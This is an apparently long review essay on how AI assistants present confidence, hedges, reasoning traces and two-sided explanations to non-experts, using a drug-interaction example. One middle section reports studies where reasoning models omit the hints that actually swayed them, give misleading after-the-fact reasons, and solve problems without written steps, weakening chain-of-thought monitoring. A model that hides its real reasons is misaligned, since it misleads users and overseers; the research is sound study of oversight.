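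In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The longest had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). So an assistant that adds a paragraph of pharmacology may unintentionally raise the patient's confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

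Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Discrimination and calibration both improved for all three models. However, nobody used such an assistant, and the researchers inflated the result by choosing the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good scores on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC over all the cut-offs they tried was still about 0.65, up from 0.59 with the default explanations.

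Matched wording improved participants' judgement of the model but not the accuracy of their own answers, because they had no better answers to give. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The patient is in the same position, so "I'm not sure" is useful only if there is a pharmacist or a leaflet to consult.

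Telling a model to sound unsure can also change what it argues. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When researchers told it to give a very short explanation of why it was not sure, it argued badly against its own answer and said a wrong one was correct.

### Hedges, disclaimers and highlights

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, studied how people respond to hedged answers. The 404 participants answered eight yes/no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. For one group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned hedges at random,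 so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a fixed disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information", with highlighting that coloured words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

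The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's. Kim and colleagues counted all answers, including those that participants might have reached alone. Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Their figures here are for the logic questions.

| Presentation | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
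| Kim and colleagues: no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedge on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal hedge on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| Bo and colleagues: plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance overall. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had effects in the same direction, but their effect on participants' overall accuracy was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people who saw the first-person hedge more often attributed it to the AI's limits, while those who saw the impersonal hedge more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources. The analysis by right and wrong answers was exploratory, so the exact figures deserve some caution. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people without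 the AI did better than any group that had it, answering 64.7% correctly.

If an assistant hedges some answers, users might take the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. Kim and colleagues found little sign of this, as people in the hedging groups were no more confident in the unhedged answers than people who never saw a hedge. But participants answered only eight questions, and half the answers were hedged. Someone who has read a thousand unhedged answers and only three hedged ones may well react differently.

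In Bo's experiment, highlighting made people reject more of both the wrong and the correct answers. Only the increase for wrong answers was statistically significant, but the estimated increase for correct answers was almost as large. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between accepting right and wrong advice, and it did so on the logic questions but not for the beans. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, takes the study as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That seems a little strong, since the disclaimer changed what people did on the logic questions, and the interventions arguably did worst on awareness. Across all the versions, participants' confidence in their logic answers rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they had decided well.

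The highlighting was also a poor test of marking doubtful claims. A model may give a word a low probability because it could have chosen a synonym, and it may give a high probability to a false statement that is common in its training data. Participants knew only that red and pink meant "uncertain".

### Labels and percentages

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, tested labels that a chat app could display. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw a screenshot of one answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave five times the correct starting dose. Some people also saw a label reading high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a speech bubble with the same information. Others saw source icons, with or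 without a sentence suggesting high or low confidence, and a control group saw the answer alone.

People who saw a high-confidence signal rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence signal. This effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A "high confidence" label made both the correct dose and the dangerous dose look more accurate.

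The effect was also surprisingly small given the gap between 85% and 30%. Each person saw only one answer and had no chance to learn how reliable the label was, which may explain part of it. People may also have interpreted the label differently. In the researchers' interviews with eight people, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked. Several switched between meanings within one interview. A patient who thinks "85%" means "checked" has less reason to call the pharmacist than one who realizes that about one such answer in seven is wrong.

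Most interviewees said they preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment people trusted answers with percentages slightly less than answers with labels. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer affected trust. However, trust fell further after a wrong answer with a high-confidence signal than after one with a low-confidence signal.

### Do current models have a confidence worth reporting?

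Steyvers and colleagues found a useful confidence signal in the probabilities of the older models they tested, as did Cacioli's 2026 study of four small models. Users of a chat app don't normally see those probabilities. They see the model's wording, which can be much less informative, as Sadi and colleagues found when they measured unprompted hedging.

The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess when they could have declined to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.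 The rates for two Google models were much lower, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. It actually leaves out the correct answers altogether:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

A model with a lower rate can still get a larger share of its answers wrong, because that share also depends on how many questions it answers correctly. Suppose, using invented accuracy figures, that a model with a rate of 59% answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, it gets about 24 wrong and declines 16, so about 28% of its 84 answers are wrong. If it had answered 90 questions correctly, the same rate would mean about 6 wrong answers out of 96, or 6%. A model with a rate of only 11% that answered 40 questions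 correctly would give about 7 wrong answers out of 47, or 14%.

The rate has other limits as a guide to confidence. A model can lower it by declining questions it would have got right, and a model that declined everything would score zero. A high rate doesn't prove that a model lacks a useful internal signal, because the developer may have trained it to answer anyway. The rate also doesn't show whether the model would have rated its guesses at 95% or 40% if asked. Still, a gap between 4% and 59% is large enough to matter. Users have some reason to take an answer as a sign of confidence if the model usually declines when it doesn't know, but much less if it guesses in more than half of those cases.

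An assistant could state a percentage when asked for one, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which this worked less well than reading the model's probabilities directly. Developers can also train models to state calibrated confidence. Whatever the method, someone still has to test the assistant's figures on questions of the same kind.

### Words, numbers, ranges and marks

The experiments suggest that words are adequate for showing users which answers to doubt more. "Sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" moved people's confidence in the intended order. Words are much less useful when users need to know whether an answer is certain enough to act on. Someone who wants to be 99% sure before taking two medicines together can't tell from "very likely" whether to go ahead, and the research on climate reports suggests that they would probably take the phrase to mean a lower probability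 than intended.

An assistant can answer that question with a number, but only if the reader knows what the number counts. A reader could take "98%" in any of the ways that Warren's interviewees did. "In tests on questions like this one, I was right 98 times out of 100" is less ambiguous and shows that the figure comes from a test. Given the results when Budescu and colleagues printed words and numbers together, an assistant might do best to use both. That is an extrapolation from climate reports, since none of Kim, Bo or Warren tested a word and a number side by side.

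A range is useful when the measured accuracy is uncertain. Suppose an assistant labelled 50 test answers "98%" and got 49 of them right. Because there were so few questions, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 89% to nearly 100%. A user who needs 80% accuracy can accept its answers, but a user who needs 95% can't tell whether they are accurate enough, and "98%" alone would hide this. If readers pay as little attention to the width of a range as they did in van der Bles's experiments, the assistant may need to add "which may not be reliable enough for this decision".

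An assistant can also mark its confidence in each claim, since one answer often contains several. It might be right that the patient should pause simvastatin and wrong about when to restart it. A single score of 90% for the whole answer would make the first claim look too doubtful and the second too certain. One of Warren's interviewees asked for the less certain parts to be highlighted for roughly this reason. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting based on how factual each part was, unlike Bo's highlighting of improbable words, made answers easier for users to check. Readers will look for doubtful passages whether or not the assistant marks them. In the formative study for *U-Lens* (2026), a tool for handling uncertainty in long answers, participants highlighted passages that seemed uncertain to them and explained why and what they might do next. A reader without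 training may easily pick out a correct but unfamiliar term and miss an error in a plain sentence.

All of this evidence comes from studies that isolated one or two cues. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that people in real conversations encounter a mixture of cues. A careful estimate of "80%" may have little effect when it appears alongside three confident paragraphs and several citations.

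### What is lost when every answer carries the same caution

A warning on every answer, like an "80%" on every answer, can't show users which answers to doubt. It is the easiest policy, but it can only make users more cautious overall, and whether that helps depends on how often the assistant is right.

The results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough calculation, because their hedges fell at random on right and wrong answers. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by about 3 percentage points when the AI was right, and raised it by about 8 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, and both kinds of error cost the same, random hedging helps on balance when

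8(1 − p) > 3p,

which means when p is below 8/11, or about 73%. For impersonal hedges, the loss was about 12 points and the gain about 15, so the limit is 15/27, or about 56%. The AI in the experiment was right half the time and fell below both limits. An assistant that is right on 95% of routine questions would be well above them, and blanket hedging would lead its users to reject more correct answers than wrong ones. The figures are too uncertain to treat 73% as a real boundary, but the direction is clear. The more accurate the assistant becomes, the more important it is that its hedges fall on the answers that are likely to be wrong. If accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one, the limit rises.

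Bo's disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, even though it was identical on every answer and so couldn't indicate which advice was bad. It probably prompted people to reread the argument, which they could judge because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that require no specialist knowledge. Kim's participants could search the web, and those in the first-person group reported doing so for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A hedge can therefore work by giving readers information about the answer or by prompting them to check it. The patient can't judge the pharmacology, so a prompt to "verify this information" does little unless it comes with a check the patient can carry out.

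Repeated warnings also become less effective. Bo and colleagues mention alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. Their participants saw only four pieces of advice each. A patient who has seen the same disclaimer under a bread recipe and a holiday plan is unlikely to read it under an answer about clarithromycin. Hedging has a drawback for the developer too, since first-person hedges in Kim's experiment lowered people's stated willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Under OpenAI's rules, whether a model should express uncertainty depends largely on whether doing so would, or should, change what the user does.

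### Confidence in the answer and the quality of the evidence

When an assistant tells a patient "I'm 98% sure that you shouldn't take these together," the 98% is the chance that the advice is right. The chance of muscle damage from the combination is a separate number, and it is small. If the assistant gives only one number, the patient has to work out which chance it describes.

Neither number shows how good the evidence is, so climate reports rate the evidence separately. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US government report in which extreme high temperatures are "virtually certain to increase", followed by "high confidence" in brackets. "Virtually certain" gives the probability of the outcome, while "high confidence" rates the evidence and expert agreement behind that probability.

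The difference matters for what the user does next. Suppose an assistant tells one patient that there is a 60% chance that treatment A will work better than treatment B, based on several large trials. It tells the patient with the rare tumour the same thing, based on a few case reports. If both had to choose immediately, they would have the same reason to prefer A. Another opinion would probably change very little for the first patient, but the second has much more to gain from asking another specialist or waiting for a trial that is about to report, because new evidence could easily change the 60%.

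Sometimes the evidence is strong and the doubt comes from a missing fact, such as whether the patient still takes simvastatin. Stating the assumption is then more helpful than saying "I'm 70% sure that this applies to you", because the patient can confirm or correct the assumption.

Some researchers have started to build systems that explain why they are uncertain. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes a method for doing this in automated fact-checking, where a model may be unsure because two pieces of evidence conflict. Such an explanation gives the user something to follow up, which a bare percentage doesn't. But Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. If the stated reason for doubt isn't the real one, the user could resolve it and become more confident in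 a wrong answer. The tests of the method assessed the quality of the explanations, but did not measure whether they lead people to reject more wrong answers or more correct ones.

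## Does showing the reasoning help someone who cannot judge it?

An assistant that explains why it is unsure already shows part of its reasoning. It could show much more, up to all the text it produced before answering. The patient with the two medicines couldn't follow the pharmacology, but might hope to see whether the reasoning covered the right drugs or switched answers partway through.

### Four kinds of text

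Most leading models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some developers let users read the full trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it. An assistant can also write an explanation afterwards that argues for its answer, or give arguments for and against it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared all four, using problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. One problem is to find the area under the curve x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. The correct answer, out of four options, is π²/4 − 2, or about 0.47.

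The trace, from the model DeepSeek-R1, starts with a shortcut. Because x² cos x has the same value at x and −x, the awkward 1 + eˣ drops out, which leaves the area under x² cos x from 0 to π/2. The trace then checks the shortcut by deriving it again, works out the area and ends with some back-and-forth about how to format the answer. The summary, which a second model wrote, keeps the shortcut but replaces most of the working with "After performing the necessary calculations". The one-sided explanation, by a third model, is a tidy proof. The two-sided explanation gives much the same proof, then lists mistakes someone could have made, such as a sign error that would lead to 4.47, but doesn't identify an actual mistake in the answer.

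None of the four includes the argument that would probably help a weak student most. The curve never rises above 0.6 and the interval is about 3.14 wide, so the area must be below 1.9. This rules out the other three options, which are all above 4. A student who can read a graph could follow this without knowing any calculus.

### Does the text describe how the model got there?

Researchers call a trace or an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness hardly matters to readers who can check the argument themselves. A mathematician can check the proof about the curve line by line, and the proof is valid however the model arrived at 0.47. The patient can't check the argument, so its main value to them would be as evidence of how carefully the model worked, and an unfaithful trace or explanation is poor evidence of that.

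Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Both models are now old and planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes similar failures without planted hints. Some traces gave a wrong reason for the model's choice. Others left out an important part of the decision, so nobody could have predicted from them what the model would do. The paper also cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

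A model sometimes settles on its answer before it writes the trace (also called the "chain of thought", or CoT). *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies such cases and cites earlier experiments in which models could give the same answer after researchers had removed the trace or replaced it with an incorrect one.

Reasoning traces can affect a model's answer, however. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein for the scientists. The researchers inserted a sentence at the start of the trace, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name) and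 others were absurd (a hatred of humans). The usual item appeared in over 99% of lists without an inserted reason and in 7% to 44% with one, depending on the model and the reason.

The explanations that the models gave afterwards were much less informative than the traces. When asked why Einstein was missing, the models mentioned the reason in the trace in 1% to 18% of cases when it was absurd and in 14% to 71% when it was plausible. Usually they gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. The test for whether an explanation included the real reason was strict, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The result also may not carry over to a question about medicines, which has a right answer, unlike a list of great scientists. Still, a patient who asks an assistant "Why did you say that?" may get a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the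 answer.

A reasoning trace is probably more dependable when the problem is too hard to solve without written steps, but the range of such problems is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed about 6 minutes at most. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated that the figure was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had previously expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

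These tests were meant to show how well developers can supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without written steps to better pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) and to some changes in model design, so this ability will probably keep growing. A leading model can very likely answer the patient's question about two common medicines without written steps, so the reasoning on the screen may have contributed nothing to the answer.

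Information can also get lost when the reasoning is summarized. In the example about the curve, the summary left out the passage that raised doubts about the shortcut, which was the only sign of care a layperson could have noticed. Some summaries are missing entirely. The Stack reported that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks.

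Two-sided explanations avoid one of these problems because they aren't presented as a description of how the model reached its answer. The model writes arguments for both sides when asked. Readers have to judge how strong the arguments are, and Palod and colleagues ran an experiment to test how well readers could do this.

### Judging answers to exam problems

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They wanted people who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to engage with an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each person saw eight problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four correct and four wrong, and said whether each answer was correct. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

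The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full trace, a summary of at most 250 words, a one-sided explanation of similar length, or a two-sided explanation with up to 250 words on each side.

In the results below, accuracy is the share of all judgements that were right. Recall is the share of correct answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so it and precision should add up to 100%. In three rows the sum is off by 0.2 to 1 point, and other figures in the paper also differ by about a point between tables.

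| What people saw | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 54.0% | 57.9% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 51.0% | 55.4% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.0% | 56.2% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

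Nobody did well. Tossing a coin would have scored 50%, and even in the best groups about 41% of the answers people accepted were wrong.

People who read the trace and people who read the two-sided explanation were equally accurate, at 60.4%. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who read the trace accepted far more of the correct answers and about as many of the wrong ones. Those who read the two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against, accepted somewhat more of the correct answers and somewhat fewer of the wrong ones. The one-sided explanation increased acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Similarly, in a separate experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), explanations increased reliance on an AI whether or not it was right.

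Palod and colleagues interpret their results more strongly than this. They describe traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, and say that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones. Their figures don't really support this. The trace raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, so it must have given readers some information. The summary also shifted both rates in the right direction, by smaller amounts. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues say that traces and one-sided explanations increased it.

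The differences may also be due to chance. Each group made about 200 judgements, so an accuracy of 60.4% has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either side, and the margin would be wider after allowing for each person having made eight judgements. The answer-only group's 53.8% is within that range. The paper's main text includes no significance tests. It is reasonable to conclude that one-sided explanations are risky and that two-sided ones deserve a larger trial, but not that the study has found the best format.

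The setup may also have put the one-sided explanation at a disadvantage. The researchers told a different model to explain why DeepSeek-R1's answer was correct, even when it was wrong. An assistant explaining its own answer might detect the mistake while writing. The two-sided explanation could be up to twice as long, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can affect readers. The prompt for the two-sided explanation also required reasons why the answer might be incorrect, whether or not there were any good ones.

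### People who could not solve the problem

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. People who said they knew it did best with the answer alone (80.0% accuracy) or with a summary (79.2%). They could compare the answer with their own, and more text didn't help them.

People who might have solved the problem with enough time answered correctly 64.0% of the time when given two-sided explanations, 61.7% when given traces, and 47.4% when given only the answer. Perhaps they knew enough to tell a serious objection from a weak one.

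The patient is more like the people who said they could not solve the problem. They did slightly better with the trace (58.9% accuracy and 43.9% false trust) than with the two-sided explanation (56.7% and 45.9%). Their accuracy was 57.0% with summaries, 51.2% with one-sided explanations, and 46.7% with answers alone. These groups are smaller still, so the order of the top three means very little. But a one-sided explanation, which is probably what most people get when they ask an assistant "Why?", helped these readers less than any of those three.

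Readers were poor judges of how much the explanations helped them. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although another model had written it without access to that process. They said the same of the actual trace in only 56.5% of cases.

Readers relied far too much on whether they found a trace helpful. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. An unhelpful trace was only a slight warning sign. The paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers were wrong when readers found the trace helpful, and about 56% when they didn't. The chance of an error therefore differed by 11 points, while acceptance differed by 51 points.

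### What changes when the assistant is usually right

Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong. Assistants that people use for everyday questions are wrong much less often, so a different format is preferable for them.

Suppose an assistant gives 2,000 answers, of which 1,900 (95%) are correct, and users accept correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. With one-sided explanations, they accept 75% of the correct answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. With two-sided explanations, they accept about 68% of the correct answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

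| What users see | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 1,425 | 475 (25%) | 58 | 3.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 1,292 | 608 (32%) | 47 | 3.5% |
| Anything, if they accept every answer | 1,900 | 0 | 100 | 5.0% |

The two-sided explanation prevents 11 wrong acceptances, but it makes users reject another 133 correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends, as before, on the gain from a correct answer (B), the loss from a wrong one (L) and the chance that the assistant is right (p). The two-sided explanation is better when

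0.11(1 − p)L > 0.07pB,

which means when

L/B > (7/11) × p/(1 − p).

If the assistant is right half the time, as in the experiment, a format that encourages doubt is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about 0.64 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 95% accuracy, the harm has to be about 12 times the benefit, and at 99%, 63 times. As with blanket hedging, the format leads users to reject more correct answers as the assistant improves.

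At 95% accuracy, neither format would be the best choice for many decisions. Users who would lose less than about 11 times what they stand to gain would do better to accept every answer without reading the explanation, and those who would lose more than about 27 times would do better to reject every answer. A two-sided explanation therefore helps only people who need to be roughly 92% to 96.5% confident before they act. The baker asking about dough needs far less confidence than that. The patient who hears that two medicines are safe together needs 99%, but only 96.5% of the answers that users accept after reading both sides would be correct, so the patient should still phone the pharmacist.

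The patient who is correctly told that the medicines are *not* safe together would be worse off with arguments on both sides. In the earlier example, a correct warning was worth 99 units and a mistaken one did 1 unit of harm. If all 2,000 answers were such warnings, users shown both sides would reject 133 more correct ones, losing 13,167 units (133 × 99), and 11 more mistaken ones, avoiding 11 units of harm. An assistant that sets out both sides of every question for the sake of balance could do a lot of harm in cases like this.

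These calculations assume that acceptance rates stay the same as the assistant improves, but they might not. People who learn that an assistant is nearly always right will probably accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones. The remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler, and a stronger model may defend them more convincingly. But a stronger model might also raise better objections to its wrong answers and only weak ones to its correct answers, which would help users tell them apart. The acceptance rates come from about 100 correct and 100 wrong answers per group. At the full trace's rates, false trust would be about 3.7% and users would reject only about 25% of correct answers, which looks better than the two-sided explanation for most purposes, but a few different judgements in either group could reverse that ranking.

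### Letting two models argue

The objections in the two-sided explanations were weak partly because nobody had to defend them. AI safety researchers have studied a more demanding format called debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for its flaws.

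Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on questions about long passages that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the most convincing one. This is encouraging because greater persuasiveness could have helped the wrong side just as much.

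The judges in that experiment lacked information but not skill. A debater could quote a sentence from the passage, a tool confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and anyone who could read could understand it. This is like showing the patient the line in the simvastatin leaflet that names clarithromycin, and quite unlike asking the patient to decide which of two models is right about a liver enzyme.

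*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate in both situations, with weaker models as judges. When the judge lacked access to a text, debate worked better than leaving the judge to answer alone. Results were mixed on mathematics, coding and other tasks where the judge saw everything but was less capable. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task when the researchers randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer. An opponent therefore seems useful mainly as protection against a misleading adviser, and less as a substitute for understanding.

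Experiments with people have had broadly similar results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from a single system. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024), people checking factual claims over-relied on the AI less when it explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false than when it explained only one side. However, they did no better with the two-sided explanations than with an ordinary search engine.

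Debate also has a practical drawback for an assistant, because somebody has to argue for the other answer even when it is absurd or dangerous. If an assistant correctly says not to take clarithromycin with the other tablet, the opposing model has to argue for taking both, and some readers will believe it. Debate therefore suits a judge who is testing a model better than a patient who wants to know whether to take the tablets tonight.

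The assistant could raise an objection to its own answer and reply to it, without staging a full debate. Goldman thought that novices could learn something from whether an expert answers objections. The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested ended with objections that went unanswered. For the two medicines, the assistant could bring up the Austrian study of insurance records and then explain why the study may have missed the danger. The reply could be wrong too, but it gives the patient a specific point to raise with the pharmacist.

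### When an explanation is too easy

An assistant could respond to this by simplifying its explanations. Most people would welcome that, and it would often be an improvement, but psychologists have found a drawback.

In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues gave laypeople real science articles, some written for the public and others for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of those claims. The researchers call this the easiness effect. They think a simple account hides how much specialist knowledge the question requires, so readers rely more on their own judgement and underrate their need for experts. Scharrer and colleagues had reported a similar effect in *The seduction of easiness* (2012), using easier and harder versions of medical arguments.

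Agreeing more with a popular article isn't a mistake if the article is right. Readers of the expert version may also have been too unsure, since a text they can barely follow gives them little reason to agree. But people can understand the words of an explanation without being able to tell whether it is true. A false warning about azithromycin would be as easy to understand as the true one about clarithromycin. A patient who reads either may feel that they now understand the matter and no longer need the pharmacist.

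The helpfulness ratings in the exam experiment look like a related effect. People seem to have treated being able to follow an explanation as a sign that the answer was right. The connection is only suggestive, because Palod and colleagues didn't vary how easy the explanations were to follow, and none of the Scharrer experiments involved an AI assistant.

The assistant can address this by writing plainly and saying what the simple version leaves out, for example: "This is the short version. How long you need to stop for depends on your other medicines, and a pharmacist can judge that." The patient can then follow the explanation and still know what they can't judge for themselves. Writing obscurely instead would make correct answers harder to use, and some readers would take the jargon as a sign of expertise.

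### What to put in a summary

If the reader can't judge the reasoning, the assistant would do better to write a short case for the answer than to retell the trace, and it should make clear that the case is not a record of how the model thought. A list of what the model considered, in order, may be inaccurate, and it would mostly reassure the reader that some work had been done. Three things seem most worth including in the case.

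The first is the decisive step, the fact or argument that rules out the alternatives. If there is a decisive step the reader can follow, the assistant should give that one, even if the model didn't use it. For the exam problem, this is the limit on the area under the curve. For the medicines, it is the entry in the simvastatin leaflet rather than the liver enzyme.

The assistant should also list the assumptions that would change the answer if they were false, such as which antibiotic is in the box. These are among the few things the patient can judge better than the assistant, and a wrong assumption can lead to bad advice even when the reasoning is sound.

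Finally, the summary should include the strongest reason for doubt and any good reply to it. One specific objection is probably more useful than 250 words of possible errors, which look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If the model has looked for a serious objection and found none, it should be allowed to say so, because inventing one would lead users to reject correct answers. When the answer is a warning, the assistant should make clear that the doubt is not a reason to ignore the warning.

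For the patient, the whole summary might read:

> You shouldn't take simvastatin while you're on clarithromycin. The simvastatin leaflet lists clarithromycin among the medicines you must not take with it. I'm assuming you still take simvastatin and that your antibiotic isn't azithromycin, for which the advice would be different. One study of insurance records found no clear increase in hospital stays among people who took such combinations, but it could have missed rare muscle damage. You should therefore hold off on the simvastatin until you've spoken to a pharmacist.

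None of these experiments tested a summary of this kind. An assistant could write one just as easily for a wrong answer, by inventing a leaflet entry and choosing a weak objection that is easy to dismiss. But the patient can check this summary against the leaflet and the box, whereas a fluent paragraph about CYP3A4 would have given them nothing to check.

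## Which independent checks can a non-expert make?

A patient who knows no pharmacology can still look for clarithromycin in the simvastatin leaflet. Many other answers include something a non-expert can check. These checks vary in how much they establish and how often they miss an error, and some take more effort than they are worth.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tries to explain why AI explanations rarely improve people's decisions. It argues that an explanation helps mainly when it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and looked for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. All five tasks with checkable explanations showed this gain. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no gain, and in three it was unclear whether the explanation had contributed.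 But Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were known, so the comparison illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

In one of the five tasks, an AI said whether there was a way through a maze. Without an explanation, people had to solve the maze themselves or take the AI's word for it. When the AI drew a route, they could follow it and see whether it crossed a wall. Finding a route can mean exploring many dead ends, but checking one takes only as long as following it. Computer scientists call a solution that can be checked quickly a certificate. For example, there are about 200 trillion ways to colour 30 connected points with three colours, but people can check that a proposed colouring never gives two connected points the same colour by looking at each connection once.

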